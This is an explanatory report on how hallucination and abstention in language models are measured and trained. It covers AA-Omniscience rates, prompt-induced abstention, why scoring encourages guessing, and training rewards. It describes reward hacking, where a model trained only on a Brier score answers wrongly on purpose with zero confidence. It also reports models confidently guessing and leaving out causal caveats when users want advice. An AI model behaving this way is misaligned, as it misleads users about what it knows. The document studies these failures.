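Results for the newest models come mainly from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. As in SimpleQA, all the questions have answers, so the test doesn't cover unanswerable ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, drawn from academic and industry sources. The current version, 1.1, has 3,000 questions, and each model answers them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

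The definition of the hallucination rate is in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The formula excludes right answers, so the rate is the share of a model's non-correct replies that are wrong, not the share of all its replies that are wrong.

Suppose a model answers only when it is at least 80 per cent sure, and its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Out of 100 questions, it is 90 per cent sure of its answers to 70 and has no idea about the other 30, so it declines those. It gets 63 right and 7 wrong. Its hallucination rate is the 7 wrong answers divided by the 37 questions it didn't get right, or 19 per cent. A later version follows the same rule but is 90 per cent sure of all 100 answers. It gets 90 right and 10 wrong and declines none, so its hallucination rate rises to 10/10, or 100 per cent, even though it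 knows much more and still follows the rule.

So a very accurate model can have a very high hallucination rate, and some of the best current models do. The table combines the latest page with Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026). Both use version 1.1. The company also publishes a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. A tilde marks figures calculated from the published ones.

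| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | ~12% | ~9% | ~57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ~65% | ~17% | ~17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | ~5% | ~37% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ~48% | ~2% | ~50% | 4% |

GPT-6 Astra (max) also had a hallucination rate of 50 per cent in October.

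When Fable can't answer a question correctly, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining, and its hallucination rate is about five times Carbon's. But only about 13 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong (12 out of 91), against about 7 per cent of Carbon's. This share is called the selective risk, and it is usually the figure a business needs. Opus has a higher selective risk than Fable, at about 21 per cent, even though its hallucination rate is lower.

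The choice between Fable and Carbon depends on the penalties. If declining loses no points, and partly right answers count as declined, Fable scores higher over the whole test as long as a wrong answer loses less than about 3 points for each point a right one earns. If declining loses 1 point, that limit rises to about 7 points. With the 9-point penalty for a wrong refund deadline, the airline should prefer Carbon in both cases.

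Journalists can easily mistake the hallucination rate for a share of all questions. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon hallucinates "at 4.2% on factual questions". The figure matches the 4 per cent that Artificial Analysis gives for Carbon on its medium reasoning setting, not the 11 per cent for the high setting, and it is a share of non-correct replies. Voss puts Carbon among models that answer at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly, so at most 55 per cent of its replies were non-correct, and it was wrong on at most about 2.3 per cent of all the questions. The same article says that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22 per cent of questions. This looks like the same mistake, since an earlier Artificial Analysis page lists 22 per cent as the hallucination rate of a Grok 4.20 model.

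Carbon's rate was higher with more reasoning, which fits the AbstentionBench results for s1.1. But the extra reasoning may also have turned some abstentions into right answers, and if so, many users would accept the higher rate.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is good at judging what it knows, either, because a program that declined every question would score 0 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8 per cent. Artificial Analysis lists an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first on a version 1 page, at 1 per cent.

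Scores from version 1 and version 1.1 aren't directly comparable. To make version 1.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the public questions and those that had become too easy, added new ones, and revised some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models had net scores only slightly above zero, meaning that they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. Even on the harder version, Fable has a net score of 67.

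### Answers that were right last month

Benchmarks like these usually test a model once, through a programming interface, whereas people ask chatbots about things that change. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a 2026 project by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, comes closer to everyday use. The charity's staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and scored the replies by hand on five criteria, including whether a chatbot expressed uncertainty and whether it acknowledged that its information might be out of date.

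Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects, such as voter ID and asylum support. But some presented old rules or figures as current. Several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and one failed to give a coherent answer.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often this happens in general. The report's description of the errors is more useful, because a count of answers and abstentions would miss them. Somebody in Cardiff who asks about voter ID wants the Welsh rule, or the rule for each nation, rather than a refusal. A chatbot that confidently gives the English rule should have qualified its answer, but a grader in London might mark it correct.

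Repeating the questions also shows whether a chatbot's answers change between runs. If it is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday, a benchmark run only on Monday will miss the error.

### Abstaining because the prompt offers it

A model's abstention rate also depends on how the tester words the prompt. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic problems. Each problem had premises and a conclusion, and the models first had to answer "True" or "False". The researchers then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" on 34.5 per cent of the problems. GPT-5.4-nano was affected most, with its accuracy falling from 62 to 23 per cent on one of the two sets of problems.

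When the third option was "Triangular" or "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown", the models chose it almost as often. One model explained that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". On ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options, adding "Unknown" made little difference, and the models chose it at most 7.4 per cent of the time.

Ling and colleagues reran the problems the models had declined, this time without the third option, to find out whether the models could have solved them. The models got about 66 per cent right. The researchers conclude that the models abstained because of bias and not inability, but guessing alone would give 50 per cent. If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of these problems and guesses the rest, it will get *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 right. Setting this equal to 0.66 gives *k* = 0.32. Under this simple assumption, about a third of the abstentions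 were unnecessary and the rest reflected real ignorance.

Even the unnecessary abstentions may have been sensible. If declining carries no penalty, an answer with a 66 per cent chance of being right is worth giving only when the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about twice the reward for a right one. The prompt gave no scoring rule, so the models couldn't know whether this was the case. According to a program that read the models' working on the problems they declined, they had reached the right conclusion in 41 per cent of cases and a wrong one in 37 per cent, which is not a strong reason to answer.

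"Unknown" also has a particular meaning in logic problems. Both datasets originally use it as the correct label for conclusions that the premises neither prove nor disprove. A model's choice of "Unknown" may therefore be a definite answer about the premises rather than a sign that it can't solve the problem. When the models were asked why they had abstained, 95 to 100 per cent of their explanations cited the problem itself. Ling and colleagues take this as a failure of introspection. The label's usual meaning in logic problems may partly explain the result, although the results with "Cerulean" suggest that it isn't the full explanation.

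All three models are small, cheap versions, and the researchers found that larger Gemma models were less prone to the problem. But any test that explicitly offers the option not to answer, including the maths test by Liu and colleagues, measures a mixture of what the model can tell about the question and how readily it takes that option.

Offering a model the chance to abstain can also reveal the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions whose options are all wrong. In one version of the prompt, the model is told to reply "ABSTAIN" if it is unsure. In another, it is told to reply "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices is correct, which warns it that they may all be wrong. Kadavath and colleagues' models had a similar warning, because "none of the above" was one of the options, but they seldom chose it. An agent normally gets no such warning when, for example,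 a booking system shows it four fares and the passenger isn't entitled to any of them.

*AbstentionBench* also tested a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's question, describing when to abstain. The prompt raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with no significant loss of precision, which is the share of abstentions that were appropriate. This is more encouraging than Wagner's experiment, where a similar instruction led models to object to most of the sound questions too. The results may differ because AbstentionBench covers many kinds of question, some of which are much easier to recognise than those with a false premise.

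### Wrong labels and unnecessary abstentions

Some of the labels in AbstentionBench go out of date. Its questions about recent events count as unanswerable if the answer has changed since the latest training cutoff among the models tested. A model trained a year later may well know the new answer and would lose marks for giving it, so anyone testing a model from late 2026 would have to relabel these questions first.

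Other labels are wrong from the start, but in the maths study such errors are unlikely to explain why the models abstained so rarely. Abstention rates on the 284 problems that people had checked by hand were within about two percentage points of those on the larger sample.

Faulty answer keys distort the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate more as models approach a perfect score. Suppose a model answers 98 of 100 questions, with 95 marked right and 3 marked wrong, and declines the other 2. Its hallucination rate is 3 in 5, or 60 per cent. If the key was mistaken on 2 of the 3 answers marked wrong, the true rate is 1 in 3, or 33 per cent. The same two mistakes would hardly change the rate of a model with 40 answers marked wrong.

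The largest gap in these measurements is over-abstention, when a model declines questions it should answer. AbstentionBench reports precision, the share of abstentions that are appropriate, and it was generally high. But precision depends on how many of the questions are unanswerable. Suppose a model abstains on 60 per cent of unanswerable questions and 20 per cent of answerable ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, 75 per cent of its abstentions are appropriate. If only 5 per cent of an airline's queries are unanswerable, the figure drops to about 14 per cent, so most passengers who are told "I don't know" asked a question that had an answer. The share of answerable questions that a model declines doesn't depend on this mix, so it is the better number to publish alongside recall.

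AA-Omniscience can't supply this number, because an abstention doesn't show whether the model would have been right. Gemini 4 Argon declined or only partly answered about half of the questions. Rerunning the declined questions and requiring an answer, as Ling and colleagues did with their logic problems, would show how many of them it could have answered correctly. If Argon got a tenth of them right, almost any business would want it to keep declining, but if it got 70 per cent right, a business with a threshold of 0.5 would be better off with a model that answered them.

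## Why do models guess?

With no information about the scoring, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63 per cent of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA and got 16.0 per cent of all questions right. When an extra line told it that only right answers earned credit, so it should guess if unsure, it declined 1.5 per cent and got 21.8 per cent right. It was therefore right on only about 9 per cent of the extra questions it answered, and its wrong answers rose from 21 to 77 per cent of the total. Declining those questions had been sensible for almost any purpose except scoring high on accuracy. Guessing raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from below that of o4-mini, which hardly ever declines, to above it.

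*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison and traces guessing to two causes. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces false statements even if all the text is true. Later training could remove many of them, but developers judge their models by tests on which guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Three of the four researchers have worked for OpenAI, which published a first version of the paper in 2025.

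### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. They generously assume that the training text contains no errors. The trained model's error rate, err, is the probability it gives to *E*.

They compare writing with a simpler task, which is to look at a finished text and judge whether it is valid. Half of the examples in this task are valid texts from the same source as the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task by accepting a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. If it misjudges a share err_iiv of the examples ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

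err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the 1/|*E*| cut-off and the share of real text that does.

An error that the model accepts as valid makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the judging task, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice as much. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

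The model can also reject valid texts. Valid texts carry half the weight in the judging task, so twice the rejected texts' contribution to err_iiv is the share of real text below the cut-off. The share of the model's own output below the cut-off is the same to within δ. Valid texts below the cut-off make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's output, because there are only |*V*| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of the output below the cut-off must be errors.

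Suppose someone asks a model for a local councillor's birthday, which never appeared in the training text. The model has learned from similar questions that 90 per cent of replies give a date and 10 per cent say "I don't know". It imitates these proportions and, with no information favouring any date, spreads the 90 per cent evenly over 365 dates. Its probability of giving a wrong date is 0.9 × 364/365, or about 0.898.

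The formula gives almost the same figure. Each date has a probability of about 0.0025, which is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date. Rejecting the right date makes it wrong on 45 per cent of the judging task. With two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and δ = 0, the bound is 0.9 − 2/364, or about 0.895.

The training text in this example contains many abstentions, but they hardly help because they teach the model how often other people lacked a date. The writer of an obituary probably had the date in front of them, but a model can copy the obituary's confident style without having the date.

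### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts a model has never seen by adapting a method that goes back to Alan Turing. They count the training examples whose fact appears nowhere else in the training set. If any one of these examples had been left out, its fact would have been missing from the set. So if 20 per cent of the examples are like this, a new example has roughly a 20 per cent chance of containing a fact that the model hasn't seen.

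This gives a floor on hallucination for arbitrary facts, meaning facts such as birthdays that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|*E*_c| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where sr is the share of examples whose fact appears once (the singleton rate), *N* is the number of training examples, and min|*E*_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Abstentions don't count as facts.

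If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate depends on the number of training examples. With δ = 0, it is about 8 per cent for a million examples and 18 per cent for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues' summary of the result, that a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20 per cent of birthday facts, is therefore only approximately true, and only for large datasets.

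The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also shows that a simple learner can get close to the lower bound on the error rate. The learner memorises every fact it sees. For facts it hasn't seen, it abstains as often as people do and otherwise picks an answer at random. So a model that imitates text faithfully can't do much better than this learner on arbitrary facts.

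Country capitals appear often in training text, so the theory's minimum error rate for them is zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and papers fit the theory less well. People also mention publications many times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. Some errors come from a poor model rather than from missing facts, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented titles are an example, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

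Counting letters is a clearer case of this. OpenAI reported in 2025 that it asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and the model answered 2 or 3 each time. Models read text in tokens such as "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, reliably found the single D. Models also make errors when their training text contains mistakes or when a question is unlike anything in it.

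### Should a good model be badly calibrated?

Kalai and colleagues remark that aligned models, those trained further to behave as people want, "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". They mean the kind of calibration that δ measures, which is different from the calibrated confidence a business needs to set a threshold.

Suppose the model in the birthday example always replies "I don't know". Its error rate is zero, but only 10 per cent of real replies are "I don't know", so the model is a poor predictor of text, with δ = 0.9. When asked how likely it is that the councillor was born on 7 March, the same model can still give 1 in 365, which is perfectly calibrated. To avoid hallucinating, a model has to stop imitating how often people answer, but it can still estimate its own chance of being right accurately. It needs a good estimate of that chance to choose which questions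 to decline.

Pretraining alone won't produce this change, because it pushes δ towards zero. If a model gives the texts above the cut-off too little or too much total probability, scaling all their probabilities up or down together improves its predictions. Training will lead the model to make this adjustment as long as it can.

The 2025 version uses the GPT-4 charts from OpenAI's technical report to illustrate the loss of calibration after pretraining. These charts are a poor example of the useful kind of miscalibration, because the questions were multiple choice, with four options and no way to decline. GPT-4 became worse calibrated on them without avoiding any errors by abstaining.

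A model can hallucinate even if its stated confidence is well calibrated. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that gets every answer wrong but states 0 per cent confidence each time has no calibration error.

Hallucination is not inevitable. OpenAI describes a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The system is useless for most purposes, but it shows that the minimum error rate applies only to models that imitate text closely.

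### Tests that reward a guess

After pretraining, developers could teach a model to decline more often, but according to Kalai and colleagues, this usually lowers its test scores. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". However unsure a model is, at least one possible answer has some chance of being right, so giving that answer earns more than zero on average. Abstaining is therefore never the best choice. A test with no penalty for wrong answers sets the correctness threshold at zero.

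A search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because when a search finds no clear answer, guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards, mostly as they stood in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including the multiple-choice exams GPQA and MMLU-Pro; SWE-bench, which checks whether a software fix passes its tests; and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users out of 10. Even there, a reply containing hallucinations might score higher (5 or 6) than an abstention (3 or 4), which would lose marks for failing to help.

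The survey is small, and some of its benchmarks are weaker evidence than others. IFEval, for example, tests whether a model can follow instructions such as avoiding commas, and "I don't know" is rarely an appropriate response to those. But the survey does include several of the tests that Google and OpenAI used to advertise their models.

The argument about scores is mathematically sound, but it is less certain that the scores make models guess. Testing that would require training or selecting otherwise similar models under different scoring rules, which Kalai and colleagues didn't do. Their example also shows that benchmarks leave developers a lot of freedom. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini came from the same company and were ranked on much the same leaderboards, yet only GPT-5-mini often declined to answer.

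### Putting the scoring rule in the question

Examiners have long deducted points for wrong answers, and researchers have done the same with models. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state its scoring rule (an open rubric), and that developers add such rules to the main benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests that few people look at.

A test should state its penalty for wrong answers because the right penalty depends on the situation. If the penalty is hidden, a model that estimates its own uncertainty perfectly can still score lower than one that happens to be cautious to the right degree. Students taking India's engineering entrance exam are in a better position because the instructions state how many marks they lose for a wrong answer.

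An open rubric can describe the same incentive in two ways. One is to give 1 point for a right answer, *t* for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. So the penalty is *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), or equivalently

*t* = *L*/(1 + *L*)

When declining carries no penalty, a model should answer only if its probability of being correct is above a threshold set by the penalty for a wrong answer. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would give a threshold of about 0.67.

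To test the idea, Kalai and colleagues gave all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models in February 2026. They also tried a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the answers agree. If they do, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it declines.

The table shows the check's effect when the questions included no information about scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, so they could be off by about a percentage point.

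| Model | Right, alone | Right, with check | Wrong, alone | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check prevented roughly two to four errors for every correct answer it lost. Most businesses would welcome that, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models.

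With open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the question included an instruction never to decline, so the models picked the better of their two answers instead of withholding both. An engineer who knew that only accuracy counted could make a system do the same on an ordinary test, but with an open rubric the system can determine from the question which procedure to use.

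Deducting 1 point for each error was enough to make the check worthwhile for all four models, even when the questions didn't mention the penalty. Stating the penalty also helped the models make better decisions without any check. GPT-5's average score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than a program that declined every question. A negative score means that the proportion of given answers that were right was below the threshold. For example, when told to answer only if they were more than 75 per cent likely to be right, the models were right in less than 75 per cent of the answers they gave. They generally declined more questions as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough to meet it.

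Kalai and colleagues concede that ordinary test questions are more realistic in one respect, since users rarely state a confidence threshold. A passenger asking about a refund deadline will not mention that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. The airline could put that ratio in the agent's standing instructions, but this only works if the agent acts on it.

### Do models act on stated stakes?

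In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) told models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, how many points they would gain or lose on multiple-choice questions. In the most extreme case, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so the models had nothing to gain by answering. They declined only 6 to 42 per cent of the GPQA questions. When the researchers removed the questions and offered a gamble with the same payoffs, the models declined it 93 to 99 per cent of the time.

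So the models could work out that a bet was bad, but mostly failed to do so when they also had to answer a question. One model was 95 per cent confident in an answer that would score 1 point if right and −8 if wrong. It declined to answer because the potential loss was larger than the potential gain, although answering was worth 0.95 − 0.4 = 0.55 points on average.

Models did better when separate prompts asked them to answer, then estimate their confidence, then decide whether to submit the answer. With a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and −8 for a wrong one, this raised the average GPQA score of six models from −3.47 to −1.31 per question, still far worse than declining every question. Asking for the same three steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate prompts. When the penalty for errors was small,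 separate prompts lowered scores, because the models kept declining questions where even a random guess had a better expected score than declining.

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a single prompt to try to improve a model's decisions about when to answer. The prompt contains a scoring rule (1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know"), a request for a confidence estimate, and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model abstains, it must also give its best guess, so that the researchers can count the right answers it withheld.

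On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, GPT-5 mini answered 56 per cent under this prompt. It withheld 64 per cent of the answers that would have been wrong and 19 per cent of those that would have been right. A simpler prompt, which only told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know, withheld 88 per cent of the wrong answers but also 53 per cent of the right ones. I-CALM did better on the study's main measure, the difference between the two percentages.

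The prompt that states points looks less good when answers are scored by those points. Under that scoring, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 0.7, but only about 65 per cent of the answers GPT-5 mini gave were right. Its average score, calculated from the published rates, was 0.34, compared with 0.40 for declining every question and 0.45 with the simpler prompt, which didn't mention points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B would also have scored more by always declining.

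Announcing the points did make GPT-5 mini answer fewer questions, 56 per cent instead of 76. But Zong and colleagues found that the reward for declining affected the models' behaviour far more than the penalty for an error, even when they raised the penalty to 100 points, which should have moved the threshold for answering from 0.7 to above 0.99. The models may therefore have reacted mainly to being told that declining was welcome.

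Moon separated these two effects, using 12 versions of four small open models. The prompt stated a threshold in the same words as Kalai and colleagues' open rubrics. At a threshold of 0.75, the models declined 20 per cent of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than 1 percentage point. Without it, the models declined slightly less often at the higher threshold.

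The models may have given nearly all of their answers less than an even chance of being right, in which case declining at every threshold from 0.5 upwards would be correct. This fits the results with the extra line fairly well, but not those without it, where a model declined at one threshold but answered at a higher one on an average of 13.5 per cent of questions. No fixed estimate of its chance of being right could justify both decisions.

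Moon also gave the models a proposed answer with its probability of being right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.037. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

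Results from small models may not apply to the best current ones, and the four leading models in the SimpleQA experiment did respond to the threshold. Still, if an airline tells its agent to answer only when 90 per cent sure and the agent abstains more often, the airline shouldn't conclude that the agent is following the rule. It could test this by lowering the threshold to 50 per cent and checking whether the abstention rate changes.

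Open rubrics can be used to test models even if the models don't yet respond well to stated penalties, since poor scores at high penalties are what such a test should detect. But the results give less reason to hope that stating the stakes will be enough to control a model in use.

### When the user wants a recommendation

The incentive account concentrates on tests, but users also put pressure on models to answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested four models on statistics that didn't justify a causal conclusion. In one case, a firm wrote reports 40 per cent faster after adopting AI, but it had improved its workflow at the same time. Some prompts asked for an academic examination of the data, and others for advice on a management decision. A reply counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another possible cause.

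| Model | Academic prompt | Advice prompt | Advice, after a request to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

The last column comes from a second run, in which Okumura asked the models, after each piece of advice, to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships". They then usually found the problems they had left out, so they were already able to spot them.

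Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful suppresses their caution when somebody wants a recommendation. The experiment doesn't test that explanation, since it compares prompts, not training methods. The academic prompt and the request to reconsider both explicitly asked the models to examine causal relationships, so some of the difference may be that models discuss causation when asked to. Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the replies, including its own, though it agreed with a human on 90 per cent of a sample of 50.

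The wording of the advice prompts may have mattered too. In the case about faster reports, the user asked "How should we judge this?", and 34 of 40 replies were cautious. In the other five cases, the user wanted a proposal or help explaining one to colleagues, and 1 of 200 replies was cautious. Okumura noticed this pattern only afterwards, and a single case can't establish it. If it holds up, changing how benchmarks score abstentions would solve only part of the problem, because a manager who asks for a convincing presentation also rewards the model for leaving out caveats.

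## Can training or a statistical threshold make models decline at the right times?

A developer who wants a model to decline at the right times can train it to abstain, or can score each answer for confidence and withhold those below a threshold. Training can teach a model to explain what is missing from a question, which a threshold can't do. But a threshold takes seconds to change, and under some conditions it comes with a mathematical bound on errors.

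### Learning from examples

Ordinary fine-tuning gives a model the right answer to imitate for every question, including questions about facts it never learned in pretraining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that this teaches models to guess. They first asked the model every question in the training set. They then added "I am sure" to the reference answer where the model was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

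The R-Tuning paper tested three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, using a score that is higher when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On subjects covered in training, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in all six comparisons, though by less than 1 point in five of them. On other subjects, it scored higher in four comparisons and lower in two. All the gains of 10 points or more came from the largest model.

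One weakness of R-Tuning is that its labels describe the model before training. It also pairs the correct answer with "I am unsure" in the training data, so a model may learn a new fact and learn to express uncertainty about it at the same time.

### What each reward teaches a model that is 40 per cent sure

Reinforcement learning avoids out-of-date labels because it scores the model's current replies. What the model learns about declining depends on how the reward is set.

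Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 40 per cent chance of being right. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Answering earns 0.4 on average and declining earns 0, so the model learns to guess.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, instead used a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the model is 40 per cent sure, answering now earns 0.4 − 0.6*L* on average. With *L* = 1 that is −0.2, so the model should learn to decline. The confidence threshold for answering is *L*/(1 + *L*), as in an open rubric, but here the penalty is applied during training. This reward trains the model to recognise which side of the threshold it is on, but not to distinguish being 40 per cent sure from being 10 per cent sure.

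Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals

*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*².

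If a model's answer has a 40 per cent chance of being right, it earns 0.16 on average by reporting that chance and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 by claiming to be certain. An answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right would earn at most 0.09, so the scoring also favours giving the answer most likely to be right.

Without the first term, the reward would encourage models to give wrong answers on purpose. An honest model could expect at best −*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0 per cent confidence would earn the maximum score of 0. Doubling the Brier term causes a milder version of the same problem, because the honest reward becomes *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half.

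| Reward | Best honest answer at 40% | Best alternative | What the model should learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0 for declining | Guess |
| 1 if right, 0 for declining, −1 if wrong | −0.20 | 0 for declining | Decline |
| 1 if right, minus the Brier score | 0.16 | 0 for a deliberate error at 0% | Answer and say "40%" |
| Minus the Brier score only | −0.24 | 0 for a deliberate error at 0% | Answer wrongly on purpose |
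| 1 if right, minus twice the Brier score | −0.08 | 0 for a deliberate error at 0% | Answer wrongly on purpose |

Tan and colleagues show that the three-valued reward and Damani's reward are closely related. Stating a confidence of *c* is like accepting every bet with a threshold below *c*, where a bet with threshold *t* wins 1 for a right answer and loses *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one. If each bet has a weight of 2(1 − *t*), the accepted bets add up to 2*c* − *c*² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. These are exactly the two values of Damani's reward, so training a model on it in effect trains the model for every penalty at once.

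### Do models learn what the reward pays for?

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, with each of these confidence rewards. When the Brier score was the only reward, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four question sets, as the theory predicts.

The doubled Brier term affected accuracy unevenly. On reading questions with some of the source texts removed, accuracy was 53 per cent on the easy questions and 10 per cent on the hard ones, compared with 63 and 21 per cent for a model rewarded only for correctness. The model trained with the Brier term therefore declined mostly where it was likely to fail. On one set of maths problems accuracy hardly changed, but on a harder set it fell to almost zero. Some problems in the harder set were clearly worth attempting, because the model rewarded only for correctness had solved 53 per cent of the easiest ones.

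Tan and colleagues call this behaviour reward hacking, but some of it looks like abstention. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, which is a good way to decline. A false answer with a confidence of 0 is more dangerous, because the answer may be passed on without the score.

A reward that is safe in theory can still reduce accuracy in training. Damani's reward lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points. Another reward that passes the same mathematical test but leans towards underconfidence lowered accuracy on the easiest problems in the harder maths set from 53 to 33 per cent.

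Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reading questions, two thirds of which lacked at least one of the paragraphs needed to answer them. Compared with the usual reward, their reward cut calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0 to 62.1 per cent. AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.69. At that level, a system that withheld low-confidence answers would still lose many correct ones.

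Part of the improvement came from having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. Without the analysis, the trained model's calibration error was 0.09. Asking the conventionally trained model for the same analysis only reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward contributed far more than the prompt.

### What a penalty for errors costs

Mohamadi and colleagues first found that 11 leading models almost never abstained when the prompt stated a penalty for wrong answers, even one of 100 points. So they applied the penalty in training instead, using maths problems to train separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B with penalties from 0 to 10. Figures marked with a tilde are calculated from the published ones.

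| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ~89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | ~6% |
| 10 | ~63% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

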